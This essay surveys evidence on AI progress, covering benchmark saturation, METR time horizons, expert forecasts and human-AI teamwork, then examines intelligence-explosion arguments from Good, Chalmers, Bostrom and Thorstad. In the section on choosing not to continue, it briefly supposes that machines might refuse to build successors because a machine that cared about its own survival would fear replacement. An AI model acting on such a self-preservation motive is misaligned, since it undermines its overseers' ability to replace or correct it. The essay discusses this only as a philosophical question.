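FrontierMath is a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best systems had gone from solving about 10% of the problems to about 25% in ten months. Epoch AI added a harder section, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best system could solve about 5% of it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 *saturated*, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

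The ARC-AGI tests are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In the first version, which François Chollet designed in 2019, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as how to reach it. People can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported a best AI score of 0.5% at launch, 30% in July and 62.7% in September.

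GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with different software around it, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers during a game. Anyone who compares ARC-AGI-3 scores over time therefore needs to check whether the software changed too.

Steady progress can produce sudden rises like these. On Epoch AI's curve, a model whose capability improves at a constant rate scores near 0% for a long time, then climbs quickly and levels off near 100%. The climb is especially fast if all the questions are about equally hard. Saturation is good evidence that machines have mastered a kind of problem that people recently thought was years from being solved, but it is a poor measure of how fast machines are improving.

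Developers can also train for particular tests. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points out that AI companies pay experts large sums to write examples and build practice environments for specific skills, such as making financial models in Excel, whereas a new employee learns such skills on the job. Patel concludes that rising scores partly reflect skills that people have added one at a time, and that models still lack a human-like ability to learn. A model trained this way can still surpass people at Excel, but the objection matters for skills that nobody has thought to train.

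### From a trend to overtaking

Exponential growth often turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. Ord gives the standard equation, in which a quantity A grows at the rate kA − kA²/K. The second term is tiny at first, but it stops growth when A reaches the ceiling K.

The slowdown is hard to see in advance. When A is a tenth of the way to its ceiling, only one more tenfold gain is possible, but A is still growing at 90% of its original percentage rate. A doubling time of four months would have lengthened by only about two weeks, which is too little to notice in data as noisy as METR's.

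Thorstad gives a cautionary example. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the history of world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of the forecast. That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* also gives a specific reason to expect AI progress to slow. It argues that the fast growth since 2024 came partly from increased use of reinforcement learning, which started as a small share of training costs. If reinforcement learning is 1% of a company's budget, the company can do 50 times as much of it while increasing its total spending by only about half. It can't repeat this once reinforcement learning is most of the budget. The article expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. However, METR found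 no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

A growth rate measured on tests may also be a poor guide to other work. Lee notes that test tasks are usually self-contained and easy to mark, whereas real tasks depend on other people and may change halfway through. METR's November update included some work of this kind. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

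Naam makes a similar argument from data on AI use inside companies. He calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the index predict task lengths of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled people. A specialist inside a company may do the same task up to ten times as fast, so it counts as a shorter task there. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

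Progress on this work has been rapid all the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help.

| Time a person needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, the rate that matters to someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it. The October figures also vary widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. The company data show that AI is much less capable at real work than the tests suggest, but not that it has stopped improving.

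### Exponential inputs

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper, investment in it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in *effective compute*. Ability would grow exponentially if it rose in proportion to effective compute, but only linearly if each equal step in ability took ten times as much effective compute as the last.

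Thorstad thinks the evidence supports linear growth at best. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

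The transistor example is a good reason not to treat hardware as a measure of intelligence. The evidence from Thompson and colleagues is less clear. Whether progress looks linear depends on the measure, as Ord showed with chess ratings. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that consistently rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is a candidate, though Thorstad could reply that an hour-long task doesn't take twice as much intelligence as a half-hour one.

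His argument is much stronger against an intelligence explosion than against machines overtaking people. Chess programs gained rating points at a roughly steady pace for decades, and that was enough to pass the world champion, because the champion was hardly improving.

Linear progress that depends on exponential spending can't continue indefinitely. If a company invested $100 billion this year and 2.5 times as much each year after that, in ten years it would be spending about eight times what the world now produces in a year. If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at their current rates, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 a year instead of 11. Assuming every tenfold increase brought the same gain in ability, progress would continue at about 60% of its previous pace. It might slow further, because researchers also need computing power to find better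 algorithms.

### Kurzweil's law

Ray Kurzweil set out a bold extrapolation, the *law of accelerating returns*, in a 2001 essay. He claims that technology develops exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and that the exponential rate itself increases. He also claims that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. He traced the falling cost of calculation through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

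Kurzweil concluded that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This follows if the rate doubles every ten years. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the original rate add up to 20,460 years of progress.

Kurzweil plotted major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and found that the gaps between them kept shrinking. Critics have disputed both his data and what he inferred from them. Important events are easier to think of when they are recent, so a list of milestones tends to look crowded towards the end even if progress was steady. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose own data Kurzweil had used, argued that such growth follows S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's "laws" can stop holding. They expected a "complexity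 brake", in which further progress becomes harder as scientists learn more about something like the brain.

Kurzweil replied that broad trends can be predictable even when individual inventions are not, just as the pressure of a gas is predictable even though the paths of its molecules are not. His forecasts of computing costs have held up well. According to Genewein and colleagues, cheaper hardware alone has given about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year for six decades. But a steady trend in the price of computing doesn't support a law covering all technology, and Kurzweil gives no good way to measure 20,000 years of progress in medicine or law.

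### How far forecasters disagree

At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that poll and a survey from 2012 and 2013, which asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2040 and, if they arrived, a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within another 30 years. Only 170 of the 549 people invited took part, and about two-fifths of those had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. Among the most-cited researchers, the median respondent gave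 a 50% chance of such machines by 2050 and a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years after that.

In the largest survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for a 50% chance of automating every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so these two events should happen at similar times unless people are slow to adopt the machines. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

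In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a very good record of predicting events) when they expected AGI. To count as AGI, a system had to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI can do the work of an AI company's best programmers by March 2027 and reaches superintelligence within another year. In December 2025, the group published a new model that put the automation of coding about three years later than its previous model did.

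| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | machines match a typical human in most professions | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | machines beat 90% of professionals at non-physical work | 2047–2050 |
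| *AI 2027* | machines match the best programmers and work faster | 2027 |

The last row describes one scenario, whereas the others give median dates, or dates with a 50% chance. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since machines improve fastest at tasks that can be checked, such as programming. But the forecasters also disagree about how quickly success in programming would lead to success elsewhere.

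Recent forecasts seem to have underestimated how well AI does on tests and, in some cases, greatly overestimated how well it does real work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a researcher who had since joined METR, describes forecasts about software for the whole of 2026 that looked much too conservative within weeks. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* predicted AI would by now be able to do real research tasks more than 100 times longer than those it can do.

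### How people improve

Unaided human ability changes slowly. Through much of the twentieth century, average IQ test scores rose by about three points a decade, probably because of better schooling, nutrition and health. The rise has ended in some rich countries. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported that Norwegian men born after the mid-1970s scored lower than those born before. They found the same decline when they compared brothers, so a change in which families have children can't explain it. An OECD survey of adults published in 2024 found that average literacy had risen significantly over about ten years in only two countries, Finland and Denmark.

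People have gained far more from tools and organisation. Nobody could make a modern computer chip alone, but a company with tens of thousands of employees can make millions. An accountant with a spreadsheet can do in an afternoon work that once took an office full of clerks. These gains usually take decades, because people have to build the tools, learn to use them and reorganise their work.

AI is now one of the tools people use, and they can also learn from it. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then improved clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began making more moves that nobody had tried before. They made these moves without help, so AI had improved their own play, though they remain far weaker than the machines.

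### Where a person ends

In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address was in the notebook before he looked. They argue more generally that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

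If this *extended-mind thesis* is right and the AI system you use is part of your mind, you become more capable whenever its developer releases a better version. Human ability would then rise about as fast as machine ability, and no machine that people could use would outpace them.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa counter that a close connection between a mind and an object doesn't make the object part of the mind. Even Clark and Chalmers set conditions that most uses of AI don't meet. In their example, Otto always has his notebook, trusts it automatically and wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true. Someone using a chatbot gets sentences they have never seen before and ought to check them.

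The thesis also leaves open whether the person or the AI system is doing the work. Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI agent can keep working on a project while its user is asleep. Even if a person and an AI system sometimes form one mind, we can still ask how well the system performs without the person.

### People and AI together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do worse than the better of the two when making decisions, such as whether an image was fake, and did better when creating things, such as text. The combination also tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone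 when the AI was better.

A person can make a good machine's results worse by overruling it. In a made-up case, a machine diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor working alone gets 75 right. When the doctor sees the machine's answers, she overrules 15 of them, correcting five mistakes but spoiling ten correct answers, so together they get 85 right. To improve on the machine, she would have to correct more answers than she spoiled, which requires knowing when it is likely to be wrong.

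Most of those experiments came before today's language models, but later ones found similar patterns. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to nearly 1,300 members of the British public. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used other sources. Many users left out important symptoms or didn't act on a correct suggestion.

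Measuring what AI adds for experienced users is getting harder. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that when METR tried to run newer trials, developers held back work they expected AI to speed up. Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most would make it look less useful than it is. Many developers were also running several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measured their output.

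### Losing skills

A machine can also move ahead because people get worse. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards.

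The doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to AI pointing things out. But nobody assigned patients at random, and doctors may have chosen to use AI for certain patients. Even in the examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3%, lower than before the clinics had AI. Since AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, the later patients may have had fewer. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that the doctors lost a fifth of their skill.

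The evidence is better for people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Those who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than other students on mathematics practice problems, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and removed nearly all the harm to exam results. Similarly, Go professionals must play tournaments without AI, so they have a reason to learn from it rather than let it choose their moves.

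### Rival or measure

If a person and an AI working together get worse results once the person is removed, the person was adding something, and the pair is a rival to the machine working alone. If the results stay the same or improve, the pair's score mainly measures the machine. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 did slightly better than doctors without it, but GPT-4 alone did better than both groups, so the doctors' improvement shouldn't be counted as human ability keeping up with AI.

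OpenAI says that people remain central to its AI research. When its agents work alone, they fail at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

Partnerships between humans and machines may not last. In 2005, two amateur chess players with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. They won because they were unusually good at deciding which program to trust and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that even a grandmaster can rarely improve on their moves.

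A person could also stop adding anything even if the machine does not improve. To correct the machine's mistakes, the doctor in the example has to recognise a disease that it has missed. If she loses that skill by relying on the machine, her corrections will become less accurate, and the hospital may eventually get better results without her.

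## The argument that machines would improve themselves ever faster

People still choose the questions in AI research and do much of the hardest work. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think progress would speed up once machines could do this work themselves, because each machine would be better at it than the one before. I.J. Good made this argument in one paragraph in 1965, and most later versions are attempts to fill its gaps.

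### Good's reasoning as a list of steps

Good's argument is easier to check as a list. He left out step 4, which Chalmers supplied.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
3. So it could design a better machine than any person could.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
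5. The same reasoning applies to that machine, and to every machine after it.
6. So there would be a series of ever more intelligent machines.

Step 2 is true by definition, but step 3 assumes that a better machine is possible, which isn't always true. If a program already plays perfect noughts and crosses, even a cleverer programmer can improve only its speed. Today's AI systems are very unlikely to be at such a limit.

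The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected to step 4, arguing that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things ordinary computers can't, so AI could never design a superintelligent machine. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. If an ordinary computer could do everything the human mind does, then mice, apes and Einstein all fall within the range of what ordinary computers can do, and nobody has given a reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that range.

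Step 5 causes the most trouble. After one of Chalmers's talks, a teacher in the audience applied Good's reasoning to teaching. Suppose we trained a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect this. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. The brain's limits would probably make each improvement smaller than the last. He notes that Good's defenders can say AI design is different, but they need evidence, because the reasoning is the same in both cases.

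### Gains that shrink

Even if every machine is better than the last, the gains could shrink so fast that they add up to very little. Suppose the first machine improves on people by 1 unit, the second on the first by 1/2, the third on the second by 1/4, and so on. Each improvement covers only half the remaining distance to 2 units, so the total never exceeds 2.

| Generations | Total if gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | Total if gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Total if every gain is 1 |
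|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 | 10 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 | 100 |

Gains that shrink with each generation can still add up without limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do, but their total takes 12,367 generations to pass 10.

Percentage gains can also shrink with each generation. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the first machine were 10% more intelligent than people, intelligence would level off at about 21% above the human level, a far smaller gap than the one between us and mice.

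A series of improvements that levels off could still take machines past people. Suppose the human level is 1, and a machine starts at 0.5 and then gains 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. It overtakes people with its second improvement and levels off at 1.3.

When Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains would reach a limit, Chalmers replied that his argument already ruled this out. He had defined the series so that each machine is more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount, δ. This definition answers the objection logically, but it doesn't show that machines could keep producing gains that large. If δ is 10% and successive gains are 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the series stops after the first machine.

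### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers relies on what he calls the *proportionality thesis* to show that the gains would not shrink. It holds that whenever intelligence rises by some percentage, the ability to design intelligent systems rises by at least the same percentage. If the thesis holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers could design one at least 10% more intelligent than any they could design. The gains would compound, so the earlier example about programming ability needed only 49 generations for a hundredfold gain. It would take 990 if each generation added only a tenth of the human level.

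Chalmers's thesis requires only one kind of machine that can always design a better one of the same kind, over enough generations to reach superintelligence (100, for example). That is easier to defend than a law that holds indefinitely for all intelligent systems, but it still requires a long series of improvements without diminishing returns.

Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says that the gap between their design abilities was relatively small, but that it allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. He therefore expects a 10% gain in intelligence to produce breakthroughs that make the next gain much larger than 10%.

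Thorstad objects that one example can't show that returns would stay high through a long series of improvements. And Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can accept that a little extra ability made a large difference in the 1940s and still expect it to make less difference later.

The example also switches between intelligence and design ability. Thorstad thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If so, something other than intelligence explains why he was better at it. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but Turing's machines may have had none to pass on. It is also strange to call the gap between Turing and an average person small when his designs are good evidence that it was enormous.

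Another problem is that any success looks huge next to complete failure. If a high-jump bar is at two metres, an athlete who can jump 2.01 metres clears it and one who can jump 1.99 metres doesn't. Jumping another two centimetres higher wouldn't necessarily make as much difference.

Thorstad's objections to the Turing example seem right to me on every point that matters for the thesis.

A better test would be to study AI systems that help design their successors. There is now a little evidence of this kind. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's contribution to the research, but this evidence covers only about a year at one company.

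Chalmers also argues, without relying on Turing, that speed and numbers could make up for designs that had stopped improving. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond us, even if no individual thought it had was far beyond ours. However, it would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the whole project, and whether anyone could build such a machine is a separate question.

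He admits that he has no decisive argument for superintelligence and that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article concentrated on that thesis.

### How soon the gains would come

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of the gains, not their timing, so forty-nine generations could take 49 weeks or 49 centuries. Chalmers's claim that superintelligence would follow soon after machines overtook us depends on the machines running on much faster hardware than the brain.

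In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an argument for a *speed explosion*. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience it. Once machines as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years if nothing stopped the process, though the laws of physics would do so well before that. Chalmers notes that machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse, but that the two processes would work especially well together.

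The conclusion is interesting largely because of its timing. Robin Hanson complained that it was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce far greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, much less than the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a person.

### Effort and resistance

Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, which Thorstad examines in detail, allows improvements to become harder or easier to find. It uses the equation

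rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the machine. *Recalcitrance* is the machine's resistance to improvement, measured by the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Once machines do the design work, design effort should rise with their intelligence. The table shows how fast intelligence would grow if design effort always equaled intelligence.

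| Machine's intelligence | Growth if resistance rises in proportion | Growth if resistance stays at 1 | Growth if resistance falls in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 64 |

Constant resistance gives ordinary exponential growth. If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, progress is steady, and if it rises faster, progress slows even though the designers keep getting cleverer. Falling resistance gives the explosive growth in Bostrom's example, where intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months.

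Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low resistance. If the first human-level machine were a copy of a brain, engineers could soon simplify it or copy other people's brains. Developers could also teach a machine the contents of the Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds this fairly plausible but thinks it falls far short of an explosion. New inventions often improve quickly at first, and Bostrom concedes that returns from improving brain emulations may soon diminish. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. Developers have since trained language models on an enormous amount of text, which made the models much more useful but did not suddenly make them superintelligent.

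Bostrom's other two reasons are that a single clever insight about software might be enough, and that a machine that came to rely mainly on general reasoning could apply it to improving itself. Thorstad says that these merely restate the hope behind the hypothesis, since Bostrom gives no evidence for either. That seems fair. A machine that can reason about almost anything can presumably reason about its own design, but this doesn't tell us how large the improvements would be.

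Bostrom appeals to history to argue that resistance would fall. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so resistance halves each time. Thorstad replies that this confuses hardware with intelligence, which grows much more slowly. The effort was not constant either, since the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

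Bostrom was wrong about constant effort, but resistance still fell dramatically if we measure progress in transistors. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew by a factor of about three million. A doubling in 2014 would therefore have added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, for 18 times the effort, so the effort needed per added transistor had fallen by a factor of about 165,000.

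Thorstad's case therefore depends mainly on his point that the number of transistors is not the same as intelligence. If each *doubling* of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, then each unit of intelligence took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, so resistance rose. Chess ratings are a better guide than the transistor count, and they rose by roughly equal steps as computing power multiplied. So Thorstad is probably right that hardware history doesn't support Bostrom's assumption.

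### The burden of proof

Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are implausible before we look at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. The singularity hypothesis, as he states it, requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are many times more intelligent than people. He thinks its defenders need many excellent reasons to expect this, and that it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that nobody has ruled it out.

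For example, someone who initially gives the hypothesis a 1% chance should move to even odds only after seeing evidence that is 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The comparison between Turing and an average person is much weaker evidence than that.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a similar complaint in a scathing review for IEET, a think tank, after hearing Chalmers present the argument in New York. He said Chalmers gave no reasons for his premises and left everyone else to disprove them. The criticism is unfair to the published article, which argues for each premise, but the article's case for the proportionality thesis is brief given how much depends on it.

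Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts a thousandfold gain in intelligence must provide evidence for it. Rapid growth often ends early, and he gives separate reasons to expect this in AI, such as ideas becoming harder to find. But predicting a smaller gain requires less evidence. Machines must become ten times as intelligent before they can become a thousand times as intelligent, so the tenfold gain is at least as likely, and probably much more likely. People who confidently predict that machines will stop improving soon after they reach the human level also need evidence.

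### A weaker hypothesis

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson separate a strong singularity hypothesis, which needs very fast growth, from a weak one that needs less. They argue that the weak hypothesis has better arguments behind it and faces less serious objections, but is nearly as worrying for anyone concerned about AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

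*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses "weak" and "strong" differently. In a weak singularity, machine intelligence only exceeds human intelligence, while in a strong one it approaches infinity in a finite time. The strong hypothesis that Thorstad argues against does not require infinite intelligence.

Thorstad's main claim is that we lack good reasons to expect machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The weak hypothesis does not refute this claim, because someone can accept both. Thorstad also says that he is not discussing some weaker economic claims, which he thinks deserve serious consideration.

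The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, assumes that superintelligence would emerge quickly. Thorstad says that without this assumption, it is harder to show that one system could take control of the world, that it would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that people need to act now.

The weak hypothesis is relevant to all of these. If a burst of progress could begin soon, people would have a reason to prepare now, even if progress later slowed down. A short burst would also give rivals less time to catch up with the leading system, although more than if superintelligence arrived within days. But the burst could end before any machine was powerful enough to destroy humanity, so the claim that the weak hypothesis is nearly as worrying needs a separate argument about what such machines could do.

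The other half of *Rebooting the Singularity* answers Thorstad directly by defending the strong hypothesis with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when very fast growth would occur. Whether this defense succeeds depends on how much AI progress speeds up further AI research.

The model assumes that the number of artificial researchers grows in proportion to effective compute, and that they contribute as much as human researchers. A reader objected in an online discussion that copies of one AI system are identical, whereas each new person brings new ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining a talented researcher called Ava whom a company could duplicate. A company that keeps hiring people eventually has to settle for weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original and could learn a new speciality. The reader accepted that a few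 extra Avas would help roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. That seems likely unless the copies develop different ideas, and an intelligence explosion would involve far more than a few copies.

The weak hypothesis is enough for the narrower question of whether machines will outpace people. A burst of progress that made machines three times as capable and then stopped would still be much faster than any progress unaided people have made.

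### Choosing not to continue

Machines that could keep designing better machines might not do so. Pigliucci complained in his IEET review that by adding "absent defeaters" to every line, Chalmers had reduced his argument to saying that a claim is true unless something proves it false. This would be a good objection if Chalmers counted diminishing returns as a defeater, but his definition excludes them.

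Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that those who could continue don't want to or that someone stops them. As the moment approached, most people might decide against building machines more intelligent than themselves, and governments might ban the research. He doubts that a ban would work indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US military might try to prevent such machines, they generally agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

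The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would prevent anyone from building more of them until we understood the risks. Chalmers worries that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have a more intelligent system that it couldn't control. An enormous international project might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could ruin it.

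Machines might also refuse to create successors. Their designers could make them unwilling to do so, or they might work out that a more intelligent successor would not serve their interests. A machine that cared about its own survival would have much the same reason to fear being replaced as we do.

A defender of the intelligence explosion can answer that one machine with a strong desire to create more intelligent machines would be enough to cause it. Chalmers thinks this is probably right if that machine is the first to surpass us. If other machines surpass us first, they might be able to stop it.

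Other defeaters are situational, such as a world war or an accident with a new technology, which the machines themselves might cause. A shortage of energy or money could also end the process, as shortages end most feedback loops in nature. But Chalmers expects there to be enough energy for many generations of machines. He is considering a timescale of centuries, so a disaster that set computing back by 50 years would probably only delay the explosion. A war would prevent it only by doing lasting damage to people's ability to build computers, and a ban would have to last as long as anyone knew how to build them.

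## How strong the feedback loop could be

If nobody stops machines from designing better machines, the better machines can do more research. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first, so the problems that remain are harder. Economists have a simple model of how these two effects combine, and most recent papers on intelligence explosions start from it.

### Two exponents

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. He wanted to explain why the number of researchers had risen enormously while economic growth had stayed about the same. In the version for AI, A is the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing to get the same result. A improves at the rate

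dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

If the exponent λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. Usually λ is lower, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling their number multiplies output by 1.74 if λ is 0.8, and by only 1.32 if λ is 0.4.

The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0, a team of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves by the time the software is four times as efficient. Human researchers can then keep up a steady pace only if their numbers keep growing.

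AI could change this, because more efficient software would also mean more researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, the amount of labour is C × A. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so growth is faster than exponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though the artificial workforce keeps expanding.

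In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every year.

| Year | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 381 | 16 | 11.6 |
| 4.8 | infinite | 28 | 18 |

The first and last columns are hard to tell apart after one year, but after four years one is more than thirty times the other. Someone would need to know λ and β fairly accurately to predict which path AI research would follow.

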